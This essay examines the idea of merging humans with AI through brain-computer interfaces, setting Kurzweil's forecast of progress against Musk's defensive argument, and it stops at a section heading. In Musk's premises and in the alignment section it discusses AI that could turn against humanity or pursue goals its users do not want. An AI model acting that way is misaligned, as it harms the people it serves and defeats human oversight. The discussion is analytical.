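# Merging humans with AI as inevitable progress and as a defence against AI

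## What it means to merge with AI

Merging with AI means joining a human brain to an artificial intelligence so closely that the two work as one mind, or at least feel as if they do. Nobody has done it yet. It would use a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Some patients already have simple versions of these devices. The two men who have done most to make the idea famous recommend the same technology for different reasons.

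One is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster who works at Google. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to connect the neocortex (the folded outer layer of the brain, which supports language, planning and abstract thought) to remote computers during the 2030s. Then, he writes, "rather than AI being a competitor, it will become an extension of ourselves." The other is Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and founded the implant company Neuralink. In July 2020 he tweeted a mission statement for Neuralink, "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em", in which "'em" means machines. Business Insider used it as the headline of a 2020 article.

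Kurzweil holds what can be called the progress view, that merging with AI is the expected and welcome next step in human development. He denies that humans and AI are in a contest. Musk assumes that they are and expects humans to lose. He holds what can be called the defensive view, that humans should merge with AI because staying separate is too dangerous.

### Where the idea comes from

The wish to couple minds to computers predates both men's versions of it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) modelled the partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to live. He hoped that brains and computers would before long be "coupled together very tightly". As evidence of the need, he cited a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to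 think: looking things up, plotting graphs, and converting other people's measurements so that he could compare them. A computer could take over that work while the human set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

Licklider planned to connect people and computers through external equipment. He wanted a desk surface on which an engineer and a computer could both draw, a wall display for teams, and a machine that recognised about 2,000 spoken words, at a time when most computers offered their users little better than an electric typewriter. He also expected the partnership to end. He conceded that machines might well outdo the brain eventually, and thought the partnership might last 15 years, or "10 or 500". Humans would set the goals "at least in the early years". Kurzweil and Musk take up a question Licklider set aside, what happens to the human partner after that.

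Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2029 a computer would pass for a human in written conversation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045 and called that point the Singularity. Musk told a technology conference in California in June 2016 that people would need "neural laces" in their brains to keep up with AI, according to Fortune's *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). ScienceAlert quoted him as saying at the same event, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." He started Neuralink that year, and Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) described its express mission as getting ahead of superhuman intelligence. His thinking has since changed, and he has suggested that humanity could succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes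 UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

### What the interface reads and writes

Brain cells signal to one another with small electrical pulses. An interface that reads the brain picks up some of those pulses and passes them to software, usually a form of AI, which works out what the person intends. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. *The Merge*, Vance's story for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that directs movement. Arbaugh now moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Speech can work in a similar way, because imagining a word fires the same neurons as saying it. The main work is compiling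 what the podcast *Elon Musk's Brain Implant Startup Is Ready to Start Surgery* calls a dictionary from neurons to English, which requires recordings from many people.

A device can also write to the nervous system, by stimulating nerve cells so that the person hears, sees or feels something, or so that a pattern of brain activity changes. Cochlear implants do this for one sense, giving deaf people a form of hearing. Putting a sentence or an idea into someone's head is much harder, and every ambitious account of merger depends on it.

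How much sensors can pick up depends on where they sit. External devices record through the skull, for example with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), so distance and interference blur the signal. Implanted electrodes lie beside the cells and read far more clearly, but Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, list scarring, bleeding, infection and possible brain damage as risks. They also illustrate how little an external device may reveal with an EEG headband, tried in some Chinese schools, that tells the teacher how attentive pupils are. Even if it measures attention correctly, which critics doubt, it may not show whether a pupil is attending to the lesson or to a phone. Subsense, a start-up that Kurzweil began advising in September 2026, hopes to avoid surgery by using nanoparticles that users would snort,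 according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

Engineers compare such links by their bandwidth, the number of bits of information a channel carries per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would deliver five bits per keystroke, because five yes-or-no questions pick out one key from 32. A typist who hit four keys a second would then send 20 bits per second. Real typing carries less because language is predictable. Licklider already called people "noisy, narrow-band devices". Interviewed for Wait But Why's 2017 essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Musk compared human output to a "tiny straw" and wanted a neural link to widen it by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Bandwidth doesn't measure whether either side can make sense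 of what gets through.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field, a definition Erler and Müller take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under this definition, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, has at most a narrow superintelligence, limited to chess. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect runs on, so a human brain with a large enough artificial extension would qualify. Kurzweil hopes for this kind of superintelligence, while Musk fears one that is separate from people.

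Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want. A household assistant that is told to cut spending and cancels the fire insurance is misaligned in a small way. Musk worries about the same problem on a larger scale. In the 2017 interviews, he asked how anyone can make sure that AIs' goals do not run against humanity's interests if the AIs are separate from humans and vastly more intelligent.

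### Four degrees of merger

People use "merge" for arrangements that have little in common, including using AI as a tool, controlling it by thought, experiencing its output as one's own thoughts, and having most of one's thinking done outside the brain. A reason for wanting one of these often doesn't apply to another.

A person can use AI as a tool without an implant, by asking a question, reading the answer and deciding what to do with it. Erler and Müller distinguish tools of this kind from enhancements, which change how a person functions, either by raising some function above the normal range or by adding a capability that unenhanced people lack. A calculator is not an enhancement in this sense, because it does the arithmetic for its owner without changing the owner's grasp of arithmetic. Since tools still help people to think and decide better, Erler and Müller group them with mental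 enhancements under the wider term "intellectual augmentation". This is close to the older term "intelligence amplification", which means using technology to raise human intellectual performance instead of building separate artificial minds.

Erler and Müller take seriously a philosophical challenge to the line between tool and enhancement. According to the extended mind thesis, an outside object can become part of a person's mind. The philosopher Andy Clark, who helped to originate the thesis, requires that the object be reliably at hand and regularly used, that its owner accept what it delivers more or less automatically, and that the information be easy to reach when needed. Erler and Müller imagine a man named Theodore who carries an AI adviser on his phone and follows its moral advice without hesitation. If Clark is right, the adviser's reasoning is Theodore's reasoning, and he has merged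 with it without surgery. Musk's remark that phone users are already cyborgs relies on the same idea. The thesis is controversial, though, and the condition of automatic acceptance should concern anyone who wants to merge with AI for safety, because Theodore's adviser becomes part of him only once he stops checking it.

Arbaugh controls a computer by thought. By Erler and Müller's definition, his implant is both a therapy and an enhancement, because it restores an ordinary ability (using a computer) through an extraordinary one (moving a cursor without moving a muscle). Vance presents him as a man with AI fused into his brain, which overstates what the implant does. The software decodes his intentions but doesn't give him ideas or change his reasoning, so he still chooses his own moves when he plays chess.

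It is a long step from there to having AI output arrive as one's own thought, and Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist whom Wait But Why interviewed, broke it into stages. With a basic interface, a person would call up a fact and read it as text in the mind's eye, which is still tool use. With a better one, the person would know the fact a second later, as if remembering it. With a still better one, the person could not tell whether the fact came from the cloud or from memory. The last stage is understanding, where a person could download *Moby-Dick* and at once have opinions about its themes, as though they had read it. Naam thought all of this possible given enough time, but expected the last stage to take a very long time, if it ever came.

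In Musk's account of merger, a person no longer feels any boundary between themselves and the AI. He wants to add a "digital tertiary layer" to the two that people already have, the limbic system, which drives hunger and fear, and the cortex, which reasons. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he said in 2017. Wait But Why points out that people say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and that someone whose AI layer had solved a problem would likewise say "I got it". The essay's narrator is sympathetic, but admits that he could grasp this only for moments before he went back to imagining the AI as a voice talking to him. His difficulty is a reason to be cautious about defining merger by how it feels, since the feeling that a thought is one's own may be poor evidence of where the thought came from.

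Kurzweil also expects people to stop noticing the boundary between brain and machine. Thinking with a brain connected to the cloud will "feel the same", he told the interviewer in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), except that thoughts will appear without the wait for typing. He sees this as a stage on the way to doing most of one's thinking outside the brain. By the time the link exists, he writes, the nonbiological portions of the mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological ones. At a thousand to one, the brain would supply about a tenth of one per cent of the whole. He forecasts an expansion of many millions of times by 2045, which would reduce the brain's share to less than one part in a million. He also describes new layers of neocortex that would allow more abstract thought than people can now imagine, so his forecast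 requires at least the kind of understanding that Naam placed last and was least sure of.

A manager who delegates everything to AI agents has not merged with them in Kurzweil's sense. A great deal of thinking is done for her outside her brain, but it is not her thinking, and she is still using a tool. Kurzweil and Musk both require the outside part to belong to the person. Their versions become even more alike if Musk is right that AI will vastly surpass human abilities, because a layer that capable would soon do most of the thinking for anyone it joined. Kurzweil would still measure the merger by how much mind it adds, while Musk would judge it by whether the AI has stopped being, in his word, "other".

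## Kurzweil's forecast that humans will merge with AI

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil places the merger of humans with AI in a history of the universe that he divides into six epochs, each growing out of the way the previous one processed information. In the first, physics and chemistry produced atoms and then molecules. Carbon was the most useful atom because it forms four bonds and so can build molecules that hold elaborate information. The second epoch began with life, when a single molecule of DNA could specify a whole organism. In the third, animals developed brains, which store and process information. In the fourth, which is still under way, humans have used their brains and thumbs to build technologies that keep information outside the body, from papyrus to hard drives.

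Humans merge with AI in the fifth epoch, when brain-computer interfaces join biological thought to the speed and memory of digital technology. Neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, roughly ten million times faster. In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible.

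Kurzweil thinks the steps come faster and faster. By his count, about 10 billion years passed between the first atoms and the first molecules on Earth that could copy themselves. The first basic neocortex took only about 200 million years to become the modern human one. Human ancestors added roughly a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while the computing power a dollar buys is now doubling about every 16 months.

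The New Republic's *The Prophet* presents Kurzweil's career as an attempt to correct the popular picture of AI as an outside threat, like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He sees AI as a stage in the growth of human intelligence.

### Adding layers to the neocortex

Kurzweil's mechanism for merger depends on a theory of the brain from his book *How to Create a Mind*. He summarised the theory in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview with O'Keefe (2013). He said the neocortex consists of about 300 million copies of one module. Each module has roughly 100 neurons and learns to recognise a pattern. The modules form a hierarchy in which, for example, some respond to the strokes of a letter, others to whole letters, others to words, and those near the top to something like irony. They all run the same algorithm but differ in the patterns they have learned, and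 a person's own thoughts build the hierarchy.

Kurzweil told O'Keefe that adults have filled their 300 million modules and must forget things to make room for anything large. More modules would relieve the shortage, and he expects the added layers to allow more abstract thought as well. He bases this on the last time the neocortex grew substantially, when *Homo sapiens* evolved. In his view, the extra quantity produced a qualitative leap by making language, art and science possible.

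Kurzweil's hope for the brain resembles an idea he met in AI as a schoolboy. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built the Perceptron, at Cornell. The Perceptron was a single-layer neural network (a system of simple connected units that learns from examples). It could recognise printed letters when Kurzweil covered parts of them, but did less well when he changed their size or font. Rosenblatt told him that feeding the output of one layer into another like it would make the output more general, and that enough layers could handle great complexity. Networks with many layers now drive most progress in AI.

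The extra layers would sit in the cloud. Computerised devices the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream into the brain and connect it wirelessly to remote computers. Miles, a journalist who covered one of Kurzweil's talks at Singularity University, reported that Kurzweil expects to make these "nanobots" from strands of DNA and to have them swim in the brain's capillaries. For a hard search, a person might use a billion or ten billion extra pattern recognisers for a few seconds, about three to 33 times as many as the brain has naturally, much as a phone sends a difficult request to a data centre. The artificial neocortex would also run faster than the biological one, keep backups and accept downloaded knowledge.

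### The dates and the arithmetic

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, a link between humans and AI in the 2030s, and the Singularity in about 2045. These dates rest on his figures for computing, which can be checked with one formula. If computing per dollar doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) over *t* months.

He writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. This is consistent with a doubling every 16 months, which would give a factor of about 11,600 by 2023. His longer comparisons imply a slower pace. A gain of 1.6 trillion times since 1959 means one doubling every 19 months, and a gain of 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016 means one every 18. The doubling time has therefore shortened a little, as he claims when he calls the growth "doubly exponential".

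Kurzweil expects the artificial part of the mind to grow from thousands of times the brain's capacity in the 2030s to millions of times by 2045. By the same formula, that thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or a little over 13 years, so the link would have to be in place by about 2032. If it came in 2039, still within his forecast, the remaining six years would allow only four and a half doublings, a gain of about 23 times. People could make up the difference by spending about 45 times as much on computing.

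Kurzweil's dates are therefore consistent if the interface arrives early in its decade or its users pay a great deal more. But this calculation covers only computing power. For a millionfold increase in computing to produce a millionfold increase in thought, as Kurzweil forecasts, the brain must be able to use the computers it is connected to.

### The premises

Kurzweil doesn't set his case out as a formal argument, but it needs at least these premises:

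1. Computing power per dollar will keep growing exponentially until about 2045.
2. The neocortex can be extended, so that artificial layers attached to it would add to the person's own thinking.
3. Engineers will build an interface that can carry the connection safely, and will do so in the 2030s.
4. Most people will choose to use it.

Together these support the forecast that humans will merge with AI. They don't show that anyone should welcome it. For that, the progress view needs a separate premise:

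5. Greater intelligence is good for the people who have it and for the world.

A reader could accept the forecast and dread the result, or share the hope and doubt that the technology will arrive.

### Will computing keep getting cheaper?

Kurzweil bases this forecast on the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of information technology to design the next, so every advance makes the following one easier. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) distinguishes this from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. He traces the exponential trend back to the machines that processed the 1890 United States census, and counts integrated circuits, the technology Moore's law describes, as the fifth to continue it. Each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep climb and a levelling off. When engineers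 could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the need for a substitute led to transistors and later to integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next, and computing to reach its physical limits late in this century.

Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* objects that Kurzweil seems to picture technological progress as a straight line, when its history is full of diversions and dead ends. Kurzweil can answer that he doesn't claim this about particular inventions. In his view, companies fail and technologies reach their limits, but technology as a whole keeps advancing because something else takes over. He notes that two world wars and the Great Depression did not slow this advance. For computing, more than a century of data supports him. His explanation is weaker than his data, since pressure to find a substitute explains why engineers look for one but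 not why they succeed. Still, continued overall progress is the best supported of his premises.

Kurzweil insists that the law covers only information technologies. When critics noted that razors had gone from one blade to two to four and asked where the eight-bladed ones were, he replied that shavers are "not (yet) an information technology". Even within AI, computing power has grown steadily while progress in using it has been very uneven. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on what the Perceptron could not do, and by Kurzweil's account it ended most funding for neural networks. Researchers largely ignored them until the mid-2010s, when computers had become cheap enough to train networks with many layers. In 1970, people could have used a chart of computing per dollar to estimate roughly how much power they could buy in 2010, but not to predict which ideas would work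 with it. Nor can such a chart be used to predict whether the brain interface will work.

### Can the neocortex be extended?

Kurzweil conceded to O'Keefe that his model "runs counter to the spirit of a lot of neuroscience", in which different regions run different algorithms for different functions. Anatomists have long divided the cortex into areas by their structure. The visual cortex, for example, has a thick layer of cells that receives incoming signals, and the motor cortex has hardly any such layer. Other evidence supports Kurzweil. In people blind from birth, the areas that would have handled sight respond to touch and language, so the same tissue can evidently do different jobs. Perhaps the cortex repeats one basic circuit and adjusts it by region. If so, identical artificial modules would not be enough, and engineers would have to work out the adjustments for every region they wanted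 to extend.

The precedent from human evolution is also weaker evidence than it seems. It is a single case, and larger brains arrived together with other changes, including longer childhoods and richer cultures, that may partly explain the leap in human abilities. Several species of whale have bigger brains than humans but no science. Kurzweil calls the extra neocortex an "enabling factor", and the evidence supports that description better than it supports his forecast. More neocortex need not produce another leap just because it made the first one possible.

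Kurzweil's own theory raises a further difficulty. If experience builds the hierarchy, new layers would start empty, and a child takes years to fill the ones it is born with. The layers could instead come already trained, which is what he means by downloading knowledge, but then the brain would have to make sense of patterns it did not learn.

The science writer Sam Kean presses this point in *We Are the Borg*, a review of the 2024 book in The American Scholar, with an example from Kurzweil. In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue asked for a body with 736 members, elected every five years. Watson correctly chose the European Parliament, but its third choice was "universal suffrage", which isn't a body. Kurzweil concludes that Watson's "cognition" was quite alien to ours. Kean asks why anyone should then expect a brain wired to such a system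 to get more than an incoherent jumble. He adds that nobody knows how much detail an artificial neocortex would have to copy. Copying the connections between neurons might be enough, or it might need to copy the chemistry inside them, which would be much harder.

Kurzweil's answer is that AI has changed since Watson, and that networks with many layers are re-creating the powers of the neocortex. These networks are far more capable than Watson, but two systems can have the same abilities and still store what they know in incompatible forms, like two people who share no language. His better reply may be that brains adapt. People with cochlear implants learn to hear through a crude electrical signal that no ear produces, which shows that a brain can learn to use an unfamiliar input. But Kurzweil's forecast requires the brain to adopt artificial layers on top of the neocortex, and no experiment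 has yet come close to testing that.

### Can anyone build the link?

The existing technology closest to Kurzweil's nanobots is a nasal system being developed by Subsense, where he became product and vision advisor in September 2026. According to Oreskovic, once the inhaled, charged nanoparticles reach the brain, a cap containing magnetic coils is supposed to control them, either to stimulate neurons in a chosen area or to read their activity. At the company's headquarters in Palo Alto, Kurzweil argued that external devices such as smartphones slow down people's access to AI, and that "ultimately we want to merge" the phone with the brain.

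Subsense's design partly resembles Kurzweil's forecast. Both put very small objects into the brain without opening the skull, and both aim to read from the brain and write to it. But Kurzweil's nanobots are computers with their own connection to the cloud, while Subsense's particles depend on the cap for control. At the September event, the company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap. It has raised $27 million and is still in preclinical work, including some experiments on mice. It hopes to sell the technology for medical uses first and to consumers later.

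Kurzweil's forecast requires a product that millions of healthy people use in the 2030s. Kean objects that cheap computing cannot speed up every step of developing one. There is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes", he writes, because faster computers do not make plants grow faster, and a drug that looks excellent on a computer must still be tested in living bodies. A brain interface faces the same kind of delay. Suppose a device takes ten years to reach the market, four for design and six for following patients to see whether it harms them. If AI made the design instantaneous, the device would still take six years. Surgeons would also still have to operate on one patient at a time, though Kurzweil hopes to avoid surgery altogether.

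Kurzweil replies that medicine has become an information technology. In 2010 he wrote that researchers could design treatments on computers and test them on biological simulators whose scale and precision were doubling every year. Sixteen annual doublings would have made those simulators about 65,000 times better by 2026, yet Subsense is testing on mice. One company proves little about medicine as a whole, and simulation does help researchers discard bad candidates early. But it can't replace the years of waiting unless regulators and patients trust a computer's predictions of what a device does to a living brain over that time, and that trust has to come from trials.

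Kurzweil's second reply is that superhuman AI will help to engineer the interface. Such AI might well find designs that no human team would. But the interface would then depend on AI that is already more capable than people, and the AI's help would shorten the design work more than the waiting.

He also relied on progress in observing the brain, claiming in his 2005 book that scanning tools were doubling their resolution every year, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. But a scanner only has to take a picture, while an interface has to stay in the body and both send and receive signals without causing damage. The number of neurons a device can record at once is a more direct measure of progress on interfaces, and it has grown more slowly. The premise about the interface is the least secure of those behind the forecast, and Kurzweil's own curves provide the least evidence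 for it.

### Will people want it?

Kurzweil expects adoption to be gradual enough that few people will ever face a yes-or-no decision. He told O'Keefe that there will be a million choices, as there are with apps, rather than a form with a box to tick for enhancement. By the late 2030s, he expects some conservative combinations of nanobots and software that "everyone uses" to strengthen memory and the immune system, and more adventurous ones that only some people try. He compared refusing enhancement to opting out of being connected today, which he said "maybe the Amish" do.

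He also thinks the merger has already begun. When pocket calculators appeared, critics warned that children would stop learning arithmetic. He grants that long division became a lost skill, but thinks the loss didn't matter because calculators never went away. He sees phones and search engines as "brain extenders" in the same way, and counts them as part of who we are.

Phones spread roughly as he describes, but a person can leave a phone at home or replace it after two years, and cannot easily do either with devices in her capillaries. Kurzweil calls it "noninvasive" to inject billions of nanobots that make their way into the brain, and Kean remarks that the two of them define the word very differently. Kean also doubts that people want the easier version of everything. Kurzweil wonders whether climbers will still bother with Everest once virtual reality can take them there, and Kean replies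 that the danger and the difficulty were the attraction.

Kurzweil's gradual path looks most plausible in medicine. A patient with failing memory has more reason than a healthy person to accept a risk, and a device that has served patients safely for years will frighten fewer people. That path takes time, and it assumes that governments will let healthy people use the devices too. It also leads first to modest ones, and someone who accepts a memory aid has not agreed to have most of her thinking done outside her brain.

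### Evolution has no next step

None of the premises is about evolution, yet Kurzweil presents merger as its next stage. Biologists would object to the word "next". Natural selection favours whichever inherited variations lead to more offspring in current conditions, not future ones, and it has no preferred direction. Cave fish lost their eyes and tapeworms lost their guts because the benefits of those organs no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without brains. Large brains use a lot of energy and have been a net advantage in only a few lineages.

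Kurzweil's six epochs seem to progress towards intelligence because he starts from humans and works backwards. He writes that when animals competed for resources, the smarter ones often prevailed, and in the human line they did. But someone who started from beetles could trace an unbroken series of improvements leading to the wing case. Similarly, the acceleration he finds in the record depends partly on which events he counts as milestones.

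Kurzweil answers this in his 2010 essay, where he describes technological evolution as a much faster outgrowth of biological evolution and says that acceleration occurs in any process where patterns of information evolve. Unlike natural selection, technology has designers, who can plan ahead and pursue goals. This is a fair defence of the forecast, but it removes the support that evolution seemed to offer. The merger would then happen because engineers built an interface and customers bought it, which the premises already cover, so the epochs describe the outcome without making it more likely.

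They also don't make it any better. At the Subsense event, Kurzweil said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". Natural selection didn't give humans a purpose, so if expansion is worth pursuing, it is because people have good reasons to want it.

### Is more intelligence good?

One reason Kurzweil gives for merging is that it would relieve present limits, such as the time it takes to read a book or learn a language. He also thinks it would change people's character. "We're going to be funnier," he said at the talk that Miles reported, and also sexier and better at expressing love. He regards emotion as the most advanced thing human intelligence does, so he expects more neocortex to deepen it. Finally, he argues that information technology has been improving human well-being by many measures.

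These are reasons to want some of the things intelligence can bring, but they do not show that more of it is good in general. Intelligence helps people get what they are after, whether or not they should have it, so it also makes a fraudster more dangerous. Kurzweil knows this, and expects the 2030s to heighten "both the promise and the peril". He writes that life on Earth will be profoundly better by 2045 if humanity meets the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that "if we fail, our very survival is in question". His optimism therefore depends on how people use and share their new powers, and more computing per dollar will not ensure that they do so well. It is also an open question whether the vastly enlarged mind of 2045 would still be the person who agreed to the enlargement.

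### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil asks readers to trust his timing, and he has published enough dated predictions for others to check it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the world he expected in 2009, 2019 and other years. In his 2010 essay he graded 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Adding the first two groups gives his score of 86 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count of 108 predictions, with 89 rated entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total.

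Stuart Armstrong organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. According to a companion post on the method, he recruited on LessWrong and Reddit, and nine of the 18 people who offered took part. A separate group graded the same predictions through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers.

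| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly so | False or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Much of the gap comes from how generously one reads the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He counted this as true because people clipped iPods to their sleeves and carried phones in their pockets. He had also predicted telephones that translate speech. None was on sale in June 2009, but popular apps did this by December. Since he made his predictions by decade, he thinks a miss of a few years should count as essentially correct. That is reasonable for the translating phone, but few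 people reading the clothing prediction in 1999 would have pictured an iPod clipped to a sleeve.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Many of the predictions were specific, and Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was well above chance, though he had no way to calculate the chance rate. The volunteers were not a random sample, and some may have known less than Kurzweil about what was already on the market.

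For the merger, the kinds of predictions Kurzweil gets wrong matter more than his overall score. A reader who had also graded the predictions commented under Armstrong's post that Kurzweil tended to overestimate change in hardware and biology and did much better on software. The 2019 results fit that pattern. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, and marked all five false. These included a fully convincing artificial sense of touch over the whole body and phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. Both involve equipment that works closely with human senses, as a brain interface must. If Kurzweil is right about what will happen but everything takes twice as long as he expected in 2024, the brain link he forecast for 2035 would arrive in 2046, and the Singularity in 2066.

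His prediction about AI itself has fared much better. He gave 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. A 2018 survey of experts put human-level AI around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029, and it later went as low as 2026. Kurzweil joked that this put him in the "slow-timelines camp".

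Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who wagered that no computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, the computer and three humans. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must at least equal that of two of the three people. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, by an implant or even by an external computer, so anyone who had merged with AI in Kurzweil's sense would be barred from judging.

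Language models have already passed easier versions of the test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* describes experiments in which judges took suitably instructed language models for human as often as they did actual humans. Judges do better in longer conversations. When Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's systems are far stronger. The bet is still open in December 2026. No session under its rules appears to have taken place, and neither man has conceded. Barnett (2020) set up a Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on which forecasters have given Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

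According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge, researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal measure of AI years ago. Kurzweil, however, writes that passing it will bring humanity to the fifth epoch. A win would confirm his judgement about software, which was already his strength, but it would not advance the interface, which so far consists of a cap that doesn't work yet and research in mice.

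## Musk's argument that humans must merge with AI to be safe

Kurzweil's case depends on people wanting what a merger would give them. Musk's doesn't. He presents merging as a precaution against machines that will think far better than people do, so someone could dislike everything about brain implants and still accept his argument. He gave the fullest version to Tim Urban, who interviewed him for Wait But Why in 2017. It came out piecemeal over several conversations. Put in order, it has five premises:

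1. AI will far surpass human intelligence. Musk called this obvious, and expected the gap to be large.
2. Nobody will stop its development. He had tried to "sound the alarm", he told Urban, and "it was clearly having no impact".
3. The more separate AI is from humans, "the more likely it is to turn on us".
4. How separate it is depends on bandwidth, above all on how fast people can get information out of their heads. If the link is too slow, "the AI is just going to go by itself".
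5. Engineers can build a fast interface, and enough people can have one, before superintelligence gets too far ahead.

If all five hold, people who care about the human future should build the interface as fast as they can. Musk gave this as his reason for founding Neuralink. In April 2017, the month Urban's essay appeared, he wrote in a tweet quoted by Fortune that the company aspired "to avoid AI becoming other."

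### AI will pull ahead, and nobody will stop it

Musk's evidence for the first premise came from games. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and about a year later it was beating the best players every time. Musk ranked contests by their "degrees of freedom", roughly the number of independent choices open to a player. Go has more than chess, a strategy video game such as Dota 2 has far more than Go, and reality has the most. He told Urban that AI couldn't yet win at Dota 2 but would. A system from OpenAI beat the reigning world champions in 2019. This premise has held up better than any of the others, although real life is harder to train for than a game because there is often no final score to learn from.

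Musk came to the second premise reluctantly. When Urban asked him in 2015 whether he would ever help build superintelligent AI, he answered, "My honest opinion is that we shouldn't build it." By 2017 he had given up on that and wanted to "help develop it in a way that's good".

A year later he explained why he didn't expect governments to succeed where persuasion had failed. In the television interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that regulation is "slow and linear" while the threat is exponential. He still wants regulation. In a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, the host offered him three ways of escaping harm from AI: safety research and policy, settling other planets, and merging. Musk started with the first, complaining that AI safety received too little investment and calling for a government agency like those that oversee food, cars and aircraft. He feared that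 such agencies are usually set up years after a disaster. Car makers, he said, fought compulsory seat belts for a decade or more after everyone knew they saved lives.

The second premise therefore rules out halting AI, but not making it safer while it remains separate from humans. Someone who expects safety research to succeed could agree with Musk about the pace of AI and still see no need for an implant.

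### Why bandwidth matters to him

The third and fourth premises connect a worry about AI to the case for brain surgery. Musk sees no way to guarantee the goals of an AI that is separate from people and far cleverer than they are, so he wants to end the separation, which he attributes to slow communication. He seems to think an AI that has to wait for a person to finish typing will proceed without her. If she could reply at the AI's speed, her wishes could influence every step it took. But they might not, since a fast channel could also let the AI influence her.

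Musk worries more about output than input. People take in a lot through their eyes, but they send information out through speech and fingers. Phones have made this worse, he told Urban, because people who used to type with ten fingers now type with two thumbs. Language also loses information, because a speaker compresses a thought into words and the listener has to unpack them while guessing what the speaker meant.

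Musk's figures for human bandwidth vary. In Dubai in February 2017, he put it at 10 bits per second, compared with a trillion for AI, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*. In a second interview with Fridman in 2024, quoted in Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*, he said that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day. In September 2026, he put the human peak at about 100 bits per second, according to a Chinese report, 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

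These figures are compatible, because an average that includes sleep and silence will be far below a peak. Even the lowest, one bit per second, is reasonable for ordinary talk. It comes to 86,400 bits a day. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 86,400 bits is about 17,000 words, close to what many people say in a day. At the peak rate of 100 bits per second, a person would need more than 300 years to send what a computer sends in one second at Musk's figure of a trillion bits per second.

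### Why he chose implants over genes

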